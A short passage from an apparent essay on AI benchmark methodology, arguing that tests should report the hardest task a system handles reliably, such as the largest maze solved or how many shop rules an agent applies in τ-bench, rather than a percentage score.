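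Narrow tests can still be useful. Raji and colleagues objected to claims of generality, and recommended tests with a specific, stated purpose. Burden suggests reporting what a system can handle instead of a percentage. For a maze test, this might be the largest maze that the system solves reliably. The percentage changes whenever somebody adds easier mazes, but the largest size stays the same and helps predict whether the system will solve a new maze. Similarly, COMMA could report how many facts the expert can ask for before the players start to fail, and τ-bench could report how many of the shop's rules an agent can apply at once without making mistakes.
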